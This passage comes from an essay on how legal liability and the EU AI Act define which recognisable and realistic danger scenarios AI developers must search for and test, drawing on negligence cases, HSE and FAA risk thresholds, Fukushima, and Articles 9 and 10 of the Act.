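A diligent search would therefore probably have found the danger of dragging someone, and a competent developer arguably should have anticipated it even without a formal method. If the rule requires actual knowledge, the answer would depend on what Cruise's engineers had discussed before October. Hindsight makes the search look easier than it was. The analyst would also have had to suspect that the software could lose track of a person it had just hit, because a car that was still tracking the pedestrian could have stayed where it was.

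### The reward for not looking

If the law considers only what a developer actually knew, developers can save money by not looking for dangers. Suppose the mower's developer spends €20,000 on a search and finds ten dangers, each of which costs €50,000 to cover in the tests. The developer pays €520,000 in total. A competitor that never searches pays nothing, and if a child is injured, it has no documents from a search to show that it knew of the danger.

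Asking what a competent developer would have anticipated removes much of this advantage, but only while other companies keep looking for dangers. If no manufacturer tests its mowers on children's clothing, an expert can truthfully tell a court that competent manufacturers don't do so. In product liability, the Court of Justice avoided this weakness by refusing to treat industry practice as the limit of what a producer should have known. A test based on published knowledge has a different weakness, because it tempts companies to keep their findings secret. If ten companies each discover the dazzling effect of wet grass and none publishes it, an eleventh can still call the danger unrecognisable.

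The factory accident of 1963 shows what a duty to search would add. Afterwards, the chemical company ICI, which had installed similar covers, ran experiments and found that the covers caused an eruption every time they sank into liquid hotter than 500 degrees. A single trial before the accident would have revealed the danger. The Court of Appeal did not blame the factory for its ignorance, because the factory had bought the covers from a reputable manufacturer and the trade had used them for decades. Even with a duty to search, the factory might not be to blame. The duty would more naturally fall on the company that designed loose covers to rest above molten salt, since it could easily have asked what would happen if one fell in.

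Such a duty removes the incentive only if developers must cover what a proper search would have found. A developer that has to cover only what its own search finds will be tempted to choose a weak one, such as an afternoon's meeting with no access to a mower. But if no proper search took place, someone has to work out afterwards what it would have found, and people who know about an accident tend to think they would have foreseen it.

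An authority could reduce this bias by giving the design documents from before the release to several independent teams who have not heard of the accident, and asking each to list the dangers. If four teams out of five list the danger that caused the accident, the developer should have found it. If only one does, the developer may have been unlucky. The method is slow and works poorly after a famous crash, since it would be hard to find safety engineers who had never heard of the Cruise case, for example.

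### When searching becomes cheap

A developer can use a language model to search for dangerous scenarios by giving it a description of the mower, its sensors and its operational domain, and asking it the STPA questions about every action the mower can take. The model can produce thousands of candidate scenarios in the time a team of engineers needs for a few dozen, and other programs can turn some of them into simulated tests.

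The work then shifts from listing scenarios to sorting them. If a model suggests 2,000 scenarios and an engineer spends three minutes on each, the review takes 100 hours. Many suggestions will be duplicates or will describe things the mower cannot do. Reviewers may also be tempted to skim a long list, and overlooking a danger that the model listed on page 90 may look worse in court than missing one that nobody had identified.

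Comparing two searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a pond. Suppose engineers have found 60 real dangers and a language model has found 80, including 48 that the engineers also found. The engineers have therefore found 60 per cent of the model's dangers. If the two searches are independent, the engineers have probably found about 60 per cent of all the dangers, which puts the total at about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 80 − 48 = 92 dangers, so about eight are still missing.

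The assumption of independence is doubtful. Engineers and language models have learned from many of the same accident reports, so they will tend to overlook the same dangers. This makes the overlap between their lists too large, which makes the estimate of what is missing too low. Two language models trained on similar texts would be an even poorer check on each other. The calculation is still useful as a warning, because a small overlap is good evidence that many dangers remain to be found.

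Cheaper searching also changes which risks the law expects a developer to recognise. If most manufacturers use language models to look for hazards, a competent manufacturer will be expected to do so, even a small one that could never have afforded a team of specialists. Published knowledge also becomes more accessible, since a model can read the Korean gardening journal and translate it. The largest change is in what a diligent search can find. The interference between two mowers' infrared beams remains an unidentified danger until someone thinks of putting the mowers side by side. A model that lists everything in a garden that emits infrared light might well include a neighbour's mower, which would make the danger recognisable before the first accident.

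The date of the search therefore matters more than it used to. After an accident, an authority could ask a newer model to list the mower's dangers, and the model may identify the one that caused the accident because its training data include news reports about it. A fair reconstruction has to use a model that was available when the developer made its decisions and whose training data end before the accident.

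If "recognisable" comes to mean anything a language model would list, the word will exclude very little. A model can easily produce the child asleep on the lawn while lightning disables the brake, along with thousands of other remote possibilities. The other half of the German limit, the requirement that a scenario be realistic, would then be the main constraint on the duty.

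## Realistic risks and how likely or severe they must be

A scenario may count as realistic because it is physically possible, because there is evidence for it, or because it is likely enough to matter. The German government did not say which of these it meant, and each reading excludes different scenarios.

Physical possibility is the standard that excludes the fewest scenarios. The mower's developer can ignore a child who crawls at 50 kilometres an hour, just as the engineers in the VerticalCAS study could ignore aircraft too far apart to collide. These exclusions are safe if the physics is right, but most of the 2,000 scenarios that a language model suggests would remain.

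A stricter reading of "realistic" requires evidence, such as accident reports, measurements or a scientific model that predicts the event. Suppose an engineer suspects that the infrared beams of two neighbouring mowers could interfere, but nobody has tested two mowers side by side. The danger is recognisable and may be common wherever neighbours own the same model, but there is no evidence for it. Under this reading, the developer can keep the danger from counting as realistic by never running the test.

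On the third reading, whether a scenario is realistic depends on how often it will occur. The scenario in which lightning disables the brake beside a sleeping child is recognisable, and there is evidence for both of its parts, but they will almost never coincide, so it is not realistic. Most disputes are about how often a scenario must occur to count as realistic.

### Six cricket balls in 38 years

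On 9 August 1947, a batsman in Manchester hit a cricket ball out of the ground, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. It struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house, just under 100 yards away. Players had hit about six balls into the road in 38 years. Stone sued the club and lost in the House of Lords in *Bolton v Stone* (1951).

The club could recognise the danger because it knew that a ball could leave the ground and hit someone. Lord Porter, one of the judges, said that if every conceivable accident created liability, nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car. Lord Reid added that if liability depended only on foreseeability, it would make no difference whether the road was the busiest street or the quietest country lane. He excused the club only because he considered the risk extremely small, and he thought the case close to the borderline.

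Later courts have warned against reading too much into the club's victory. The High Court's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) concerned a woman hit in the eye by a cricket ball as she walked past a pitch in a London park. The judge read the 1951 case as requiring courts to consider how likely an accident is, how serious it could be and what precautions are available. He also quoted a legal textbook's warning that disregarding a low likelihood is not always reasonable. The woman lost, largely because anyone on the path could see adults playing cricket and a warning sign would have added nothing. A mower manufacturer could not use that argument, because a crawling infant cannot know that the camera works badly at dusk.

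A cricket club also has only one ground, whereas the same software runs in every mower. If a company ran 10,000 identical grounds, players would hit nearly 1,600 balls a year into neighbouring roads, and one would eventually injure someone. A test of likelihood therefore has to specify whether the probability applies to one mower or to all of them.

### Weighing probability, harm and cost

In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board.

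Judge Learned Hand answered with a formula. Let *P* be the probability of the accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for not taking the precautions if *B* < *P* × *L*. Hand put no numbers into the formula, but reasoned that the danger in a crowded wartime harbour was high enough for the owner to need an attendant on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

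Suppose that each mower has a one-in-a-million chance, over its lifetime, of injuring an infant on wet grass at dusk, and that the injury would cost €2 million. *P* × *L* is then €2 per mower, or €200,000 for a fleet of 100,000. Staged tests and a software correction that together cost €50,000 are therefore required. A bumper sensor at €60 per mower would cost €6 million, far more than this scenario alone justifies. But the sensor also works in hundreds of other scenarios, and if it prevents injuries with an expected cost of €100 per mower across all of them, it is required as well. A rule that assesses scenarios one at a time can therefore miss the most useful safeguards.

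British workplace law gives more weight to safety. The Commission unsuccessfully challenged the law's "reasonably practicable" limit in 2007. The key case on that limit is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between its cost and the risk. A precaution may therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

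The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values that harm at about £37 million in 2003 prices. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, or 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life, so the expected loss over that period is £9,283. Under Hand's formula, the company would not have to spend more than that to remove the danger. HSE considers that the company might have to spend up to ten times as much, or about £93,000.

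The checklist also requires companies to count every benefit of a measure, including its effect on other kinds of accident, which would help the case for the bumper sensor. It does not allow companies to use such a calculation to justify ignoring established good practice.

A large possible harm can make people forget about probability. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's staff, describes spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as "obviously proportionate", without giving the chance of the explosion. Using the checklist's value for a death and its factor of ten, the spending is proportionate only if the chance is at least about 1 in 2,000 over the life of the plant. The explosion in the checklist has a chance of 1 in 4,000, so £1 million would be too much to spend on preventing it even if it would kill 150 people.

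Neither approach has a fixed probability below which a company can ignore a danger. HSE says in its guidance on these judgements that whether to consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on its consequences.

### Aviation's scale

Aviation regulators express the same idea as numerical limits. The table shows the limits for airliner systems in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

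| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

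The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit of one occurrence in a billion flight hours for a single failure comes from dividing a limit on the total danger by the number of possible failures. The aim is to have less than one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, assuming a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause such an accident.

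Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers calculate the rate instead. If three independent parts each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. The FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough, because its inputs are uncertain. FAA guidance also calls for a design in which no single failure leads to a catastrophe.

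This method suits parts such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates engineers know from long experience. It works less well for learned models. If a developer installed three copies of the mower's image recognition model, all three would mistake the striped sleepsuit for grass at the same moment. The failures are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would make the mower look far safer than it is.

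### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2002 a Japanese government body published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the country's coast. Six years later, according to the trade publication NEI Magazine, a unit of the power company TEPCO used it to estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the plant's design allowed for a tsunami of roughly 6 metres. TEPCO had built no defences against the higher wave by 11 March 2011, when a tsunami of about 15 metres flooded the site and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

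Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the estimate was credible enough to require action. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that it was and ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion at the time. Fortune (2022) described this as the first verdict against TEPCO executives. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The court found that the experts' predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders who had brought the case said they would appeal.

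Everyone accepted that a wave of this height was physically possible. The courts differed over how good the evidence for it had to be, which may depend on what the evidence is meant to justify. In a 2019 criminal trial, the Tokyo District Court had acquitted three executives because it did not consider the assessment reliable enough to justify halting the reactors. The anti-nuclear group CNIC points out in *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit* that the court did not rule on other precautions. Halting a nuclear plant for years is extremely expensive, so evidence too weak to justify it may still be strong enough to justify watertight doors and backup generators on higher ground, which cost much less.

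Adding a scenario to an AI system's tests usually costs far less than withdrawing the product, so a developer should need less evidence to test for a danger than a regulator needs to ban the system because of it.

In June 2022, the Supreme Court of Japan ruled that the government was not liable for failing to make TEPCO act, because defences based on the assessment might not have prevented the accident (*Judgments of the Supreme Court*, 2022). According to the industry body JAIF, the assessment assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.2. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.1 and released roughly 22 times as much energy, so a seawall designed for the smaller earthquake would probably not have kept the water out.

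This argument is convincing if the scenario is a wave from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake and the precaution is a wall. It is weaker if the scenario is any seawater flood that cuts off the plant's power, because watertight rooms and higher generators could have helped against a wave of either origin. A developer who tests only the exact event in an expert's model may likewise miss a simpler, more general danger.

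The evacuees could get compensation from TEPCO without proving that the tsunami was foreseeable, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable regardless of fault. In September 2026, an Osaka court ordered the company to pay 103 of them about 90 million yen in total (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). Following the 2022 ruling, the court did not hold the government responsible.

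### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled many of San Francisco's traffic signals. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it could proceed. The power cut produced so many requests in a short time that the staff fell behind.

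A single dark traffic signal is an ordinary event, and Waymo had prepared for it. Many dark at once is rare, but far more likely than if signals failed independently, because nearby signals share a power supply. Suppose that each signal is dark for one hour in 1,000. If ten signals failed independently, all ten would be dark together for one hour in 10³⁰. But if they share a supply that fails for one day every ten years, they are all dark together for about one hour in 3,650.

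The effect on the remote staff can be just as abrupt. Suppose 20 people each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day they receive five a minute and every car gets a quick answer. If a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute and reaches 300 after five minutes. A developer could test one car at a dark signal thousands of times without discovering this problem, because it appears only when many cars need help at once.

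A city-wide power cut was realistic on all three readings. It was physically possible, blackouts in other cities were evidence for it, and a company that plans to operate for decades can expect one. The harm is harder to classify because stalled cars mostly cause delays, but they could have blocked ambulances if an earthquake had caused the power cut. The developer would have to consider what else is likely to happen at the same time before deciding that the scenario is too harmless to test.

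### For and against a cut-off

A legislator could define "realistic" by setting a minimum probability and letting developers ignore everything below it. This would help developers concentrate on the dangers that cause most accidents. If a language model lists 2,000 scenarios and only 150 exceed the cut-off, testers can study those 150 properly instead of spending a few minutes on each of the 2,000. HSE similarly argues for limiting risk assessments to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, because formally addressing every hazard would be an "excessive and largely useless burden". A number also gives developers more certainty than the word "realistic". EU rules for automated vehicles already contain a numerical criterion.

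But a cut-off based on probability alone excludes rare catastrophes. Suppose the cut-off for driverless buses is 1 in 10,000 per bus per year. A closing door that bruises a passenger's arm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and costs €500, so the expected yearly loss is €0.50 per bus. A collision at a level crossing that kills 20 people has a 1 in 100,000 chance and costs €40 million, so the expected yearly loss is €400 per bus. The developer would have to test for the door injury but could ignore the collision, even though its expected loss is 800 times as high.

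A developer can also push almost any scenario below the cut-off by describing it more narrowly. Suppose a child crosses a mower's path at dusk once in 1,000 mower-years. If the developer distinguishes ten kinds of clothing, ten distances and ten directions, it gets 1,000 scenarios with an average probability of one in a million. Most or all of them would fall below a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, even though their combined probability is 100 times the cut-off. A cut-off therefore makes sense only for scenarios that the regulator has described, or for the total probability of everything the developer leaves out.

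The provider usually estimates the probabilities, and it saves money if they are low. Even an honest provider may have little evidence to base them on. HSE notes that some inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the best estimate for a scenario is 1 in 60,000, a factor of three means the true figure could be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 180,000. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, the provider could defend either including the scenario or leaving it out. A regulator could remove some of this freedom by comparing the cut-off with the highest probability in the range.

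That would not stop a provider from falsifying the data. In September 2026 the president and the chairperson of Chubu Electric, another Japanese power company, announced they would resign because the company had manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors. It had done so for years, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, and is withdrawing its applications to restart the reactors. At TEPCO, by contrast, the company's own staff had produced an alarming estimate. Regulators therefore need access to a provider's internal estimates as well as the ones it submits, and someone independent has to check the data behind them.

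### A threshold that moves with severity

The problem of rare catastrophes shrinks if the probability threshold is lower for more severe harms, as in aviation. A regulator might require mower manufacturers to cover any scenario with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance per mower-year of causing a serious injury, or at least a 1 in 10 million chance per mower-year of killing someone. The HSE checklist values a death at about 65 times a serious injury, so a threshold based on expected loss would be about 65 times lower for deaths, which is somewhat less strict than aviation's factor of 100 per step.

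Arguably, the threshold should also be lowered further when one event could kill many people. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and that decisions about precautions should reflect this. This argument is open to dispute, because ten people die in either case. But large accidents can also do damage that a count of deaths leaves out, such as forcing a whole region to evacuate.

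If the probability threshold falls as severity rises, providers must estimate severity as well as probability, which gives them a second figure they could understate. Such a threshold is also hard to apply when the imagined harm is enormous. If an event could kill a million people, the threshold might be one in a trillion, and no evidence can show whether the probability of an unprecedented event is above or below that. Anyone could then put a scenario on the list by imagining a large enough disaster. This problem is greatest for the catastrophic risks of frontier AI models, which have no long accident record.

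A regulator could also require a plausible account of how the disaster would happen, with some evidence for each step, before the low threshold applies. TEPCO's estimate would have met this condition because it rested on a published assessment and a calculation of the wave's height. The story of the lightning and the sleeping child might meet it too, but would still be too improbable to cover.

Sometimes nobody can estimate even a rough probability. So many different events can force people to evacuate an aircraft that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for emergency exits and cabin lighting, or calculate how likely those scenarios are. It therefore exempts this equipment from the probability limits and accepts particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. A regulator could likewise require robot mowers to have a bumper sensor.

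## What the EU AI Act requires of data and testing

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with data and testing in two articles. Article 10 sets quality requirements for the data behind high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to look for risks, reduce them and test the result. How much a provider has to cover depends on both articles. The Act contains neither the Commission's phrase "all relevant scenarios" nor Germany's limit to recognisable and realistic ones.

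### From "all relevant scenarios" to "complete"

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act dropped the reference to scenarios and dangerous situations. Its Article 10(3) required training, validation and testing data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". This extended the duty to test data, as Germany had suggested, but removed the qualifiers "reasonable assurances" and "sufficiently" from the 2020 sentence. "Complete" was also wider in one respect, because it applied to harmless situations as well as dangerous ones.

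One of the proposal's recitals set a milder standard, under which data had to be "sufficiently" relevant, representative, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose of the system". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts can use them to interpret an article, but they cannot override it, so a provider could not safely rely on the milder standard.

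Companies and some legal scholars objected that nobody could meet the requirement. "Free of errors" was the easier part to criticise. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. "Complete", like the White Paper's phrase, didn't specify which situations the data had to cover. It also conflicted with data protection law, under which companies should collect no more personal data than they need. Nessler and Hochreiter's group, which wanted certification to centre on random sampling, objected instead that the draft set no testable level of quality.

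The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, and the European Parliament both softened the text.

| Version | Representative | Errors | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "representative" | "free of errors" | "complete" |
| Council, December 2022 | "representative" | Free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Complete "to the best extent possible" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" | "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose" |
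| Final Act, 2024 | "sufficiently representative" | Free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Complete "to the best extent possible", "in view of the intended purpose" |

The final wording largely answers the objection about errors. It only partly answers the objection about completeness, because providers can now judge completeness against the system's intended purpose but still have no list of what the data must cover. On the conflict over personal data, a recital of the final Act states that the requirement should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. The complaint about testable quality remains, since neither article gives a figure to test against.

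Readers can easily overlook how much the softening matters. The European Commission's *Article 10* still describes the required data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors" in the summary above the legal text, much as in 2021. That description is not binding, but a small company might well read only the summary.

### Which systems the articles cover, and from when

Articles 9 and 10 do not apply to many dangerous machines, including cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that these products fall under Section B of the Act's first annex, to which only a few other provisions apply. The two articles can still influence these products indirectly, because the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain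 rules under the products' own laws. EASA's proposal on data for aviation is an example.

For the products in Section A, which in 2024 included toys, lifts, medical devices and machinery, the Act applies alongside the product's own safety law. A 2026 amendment allows the Commission to restrict individual requirements, including those on data and risk, where the product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The same amendment changed the EU's Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer of robot mowers would have to start with that law. The mower example below only illustrates what the wording of Articles 9 and 10 would require.

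Both articles apply directly to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's third annex, including software that evaluates emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. A mistake by such software can be fatal, and its provider has no special regulation for call centres to rely on. For most uses on the list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

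As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with either article. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for products. The regulation also moved a permission to process sensitive personal data out of Article 10, but it did not change the wording on completeness, the setting of use or risk management.

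Lawmakers made the changes partly because technical standards were late, according to the second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to when support such as these standards was ready. The final text sets fixed delays instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if nobody has finished a standard that explains "complete".

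The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and these could fill part of the gap. The draft guidelines described in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. They help a company determine whether Article 10 applies to it, but not how many recordings it needs.

### How complete the data must be

Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and ranks them. Under Article 10(3), the software's data must be "complete", a word the Act does not define. Data engineers often use it to mean that no record has missing values. A set of 50,000 calls would then be complete if every recording had a time, a transcript and the patient's diagnosis, even if none of the calls was about a stroke. In the broader sense that York's safety researchers use, the set would be incomplete because it lacks a kind of situation that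 the software will have to handle.

The broader sense of "complete" fits the article better. The data must be complete "in view of the intended purpose", and a dataset without strokes is inadequate for ranking emergencies, even if its records have no gaps. The narrow sense is still possible, since the purpose also determines which fields a record needs. If courts adopted it, "complete" would retain little of the White Paper's idea, and the duty to include dangerous situations would have to rest on "representative" and on Article 10(4).

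The phrase "to the best extent possible" turns what had been a duty of result into nearly a duty of conduct. It is stricter than the "reasonably practicable" standard in British workplace law because it does not mention cost. Read literally, it sets no limit, since a provider can nearly always record one more call. Article 8 offers a way to limit it by requiring providers to take into account the intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting the requirements. A court could therefore interpret "possible" as whatever good industry practice achieves.

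The English wording leaves some doubt about whether the purpose qualifies all four requirements or only completeness. The German version of the Act, which has equal authority, puts the reference to the purpose first, so that it applies to relevance, representativeness, freedom from errors and completeness. In the German, "so weit wie möglich" (as far as possible) also clearly applies to both freedom from errors and completeness.

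The provider largely decides what the intended purpose is. Under Article 3, the intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A mower manufacturer could therefore reduce the data it needs by writing "daytime use only" in the manual. But if its advertisement shows the mower working at dusk, the intended purpose arguably includes dusk, and the data should cover it.

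Article 10(4) adds something close to an operational domain. Data must take into account, to the extent that the system's purpose requires, what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people are supposed to use it. Call-ranking software for an Alpine region would need data on avalanche accidents, local dialects and calls with poor reception. The behavioural setting includes callers who whisper because an intruder is in the house. Software that ranks calls on its own also needs a different selection of difficult cases from software that only makes suggestions to a human dispatcher.

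Parliament wanted this paragraph to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well, but the final text leaves that out. A recital on risk management likewise says that providers need not give a system specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider it. If a mower's manual forbids evening use and no advertisement suggests it, the provider can therefore argue that its training data need no pictures of children at dusk, even though it knows that some owners will mow then, and the child's protection would have to come from Article 9.

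Article 10(3) also settles the conflict between "representative" and "complete". It allows providers to meet the requirements with a combination of data sets, so they can keep one that mirrors normal use and another that concentrates on rare emergencies. But the provision could also be read as counting the training and test sets together as the combination. A provider could then put all its recordings of whispering callers into the training set and have complete data without any evidence that the software understands whispering.

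Finally, Article 10(2)(h) requires providers to identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance" and work out how to address them. The 2021 proposal referred to "any possible" gaps, which came closer to demanding a complete list. The new wording is partly circular, because a gap matters only if leaving it would make the data fail the article, and that depends on what "complete" means. The requirement is still useful because the technical documentation must demonstrate compliance under Article 11, so an authority can ask to see how the provider searched for gaps. The authority would have reason to be suspicious if a provider of call-ranking software listed none.

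### The risks a provider has to find

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a process that the provider repeats and updates for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the AI system as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also evaluate other risks discovered once the AI system is on the market.

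The Act is slightly unclear about whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse or only evaluate them. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes the evaluation of misuse. But Article 9(2)(a), on identifying risks, mentions only intended use, and the step on measures refers back to the risks identified there. Taken literally, that step would let a provider estimate the danger of forbidden evening mowing and do nothing about it. A court would probably follow Article 9(5), because there is little point in making providers evaluate a danger they may then ignore.

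The definition of misuse includes some technical surprises, because it covers uses that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". But two neighbours who run the same model of mower side by side are using the mowers as intended. The provider therefore has to consider interference between the infrared beams as part of intended use, if it was reasonably foreseeable.

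Article 9(3) excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. This limit, which originated in the Council, applies whether or not the provider can foresee the risk. For example, a provider of software that ranks emergency calls can foresee that a city may have too few ambulances on New Year's Eve, but it cannot fix the shortage by changing the software.

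Any remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Because of the second condition, a provider gains nothing by splitting one scenario into many narrow ones, as it could under a probability cut-off. Providers must also reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", again with no mention of cost. The article softens this requirement by referring to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. The article does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider will judge it first, and an authority may disagree later.

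Two further duties help when the data have known gaps. Providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, so a mower's developer could not easily justify tests that used only adult dummies. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstance of use that may lead to risks, so that a hospital or call centre that buys the system can take its own precautions. Instructions are less effective at protecting people who cannot read them, such as a crawling infant.

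### Thresholds fixed before the test

Under Article 9(8), providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A provider that sets a threshold of 95 per cent accuracy and measures 94 therefore cannot lower the threshold afterwards to pass. But the provider chooses both the threshold and the metric, and the choice of metric can matter more.

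Suppose that 1 per cent of emergency calls concern strokes, and the provider requires the software to classify 98 per cent of all calls correctly. A version that misses every stroke but makes no other mistakes scores 99 per cent and passes. If the provider instead requires 95 per cent confidence that the software misses fewer than 1 in 100 strokes, the software must classify about 300 stroke calls without a miss, by the rule of three. A random sample of 10,000 calls would contain only about 100 stroke calls, so even a perfect result could not rule out a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent at that confidence level. The provider would need about 30,000 random calls or a separate collection of stroke calls.

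A strict threshold for a specific danger can therefore force a provider to obtain test data that the word "complete" does not clearly require. This works only for dangers that someone has named in advance, and the Act relies on the search for foreseeable risks to name them. The articles also differ on the aim of testing. Article 3 defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that will "confirm the expected performance" of a system, whereas under Article 9, tests should help find the right safety measures. A provider who tests only to confirm expected performance will tend to choose ordinary calls.

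### What became of the two positions of 2020

Article 9 sets a limit similar to the "recognisable" half of Germany's. A provider must deal with the risks it knows of and those a competent provider would anticipate. It does not have to find a danger before the sale that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but it must evaluate the danger once it shows up in monitoring data. The German government had not asked for this later evaluation in its sentence on data, although its wish for incident reports had a similar aim.

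The "realistic" half came closest to becoming law in the Council's December 2022 version, which required providers to identify the foreseeable risks "most likely to occur". That wording would have put probability first and could have excused a provider for ignoring a rare catastrophe. The final text dropped it. Because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, a provider has to weigh both before judging the remaining risk acceptable. Article 9 also does not include Germany's suggestion that evaluators should be able to consider theoretically conceivable scenarios before a system goes into use.

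Article 10 keeps part of the full-coverage duty, because its completeness requirement does not depend on whether a situation is foreseeable or likely. This makes little difference for dangers that nobody has thought of, because the provider only has to do what is "possible". It matters for scenarios that are recognisable, improbable and easy to include. Suppose a caller in the mountains uses a satellite phone, whose delay makes people talk over each other. Such calls may be so rare that a provider could dismiss them as unrealistic under the German proposal. But an engineer can add the delay to existing recordings in an afternoon. On the broad reading of "complete", Article 10 requires the provider to include such calls if the software is for use in the mountains.

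A provider could reply that the state of the art does not require this, or that it cannot include all of the thousands of equally rare variations. The reply has some force, because small costs add up, but the provider would then have to explain why it chose the variations it did. The obvious reasons would be how likely and how severe each one is, so the provider would be using the approach of Article 9 to set priorities under Article 10. The Act does not explicitly provide for this, so until a court or a standard settles the question, cautious providers will probably collect more than the German limit would have required.

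### Standards for risk management and data

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. According to that request, providers have an incentive to follow these standards because once the EU's Official Journal lists one, authorities must presume that a high-risk system conforming to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission reviews each standard before listing it and lists only those that accurately reflect the law.

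By December 2026, the Official Journal had listed one such standard. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the listing to 14 October. The two standards that matter most for coverage, on risk management and data quality, were still under development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

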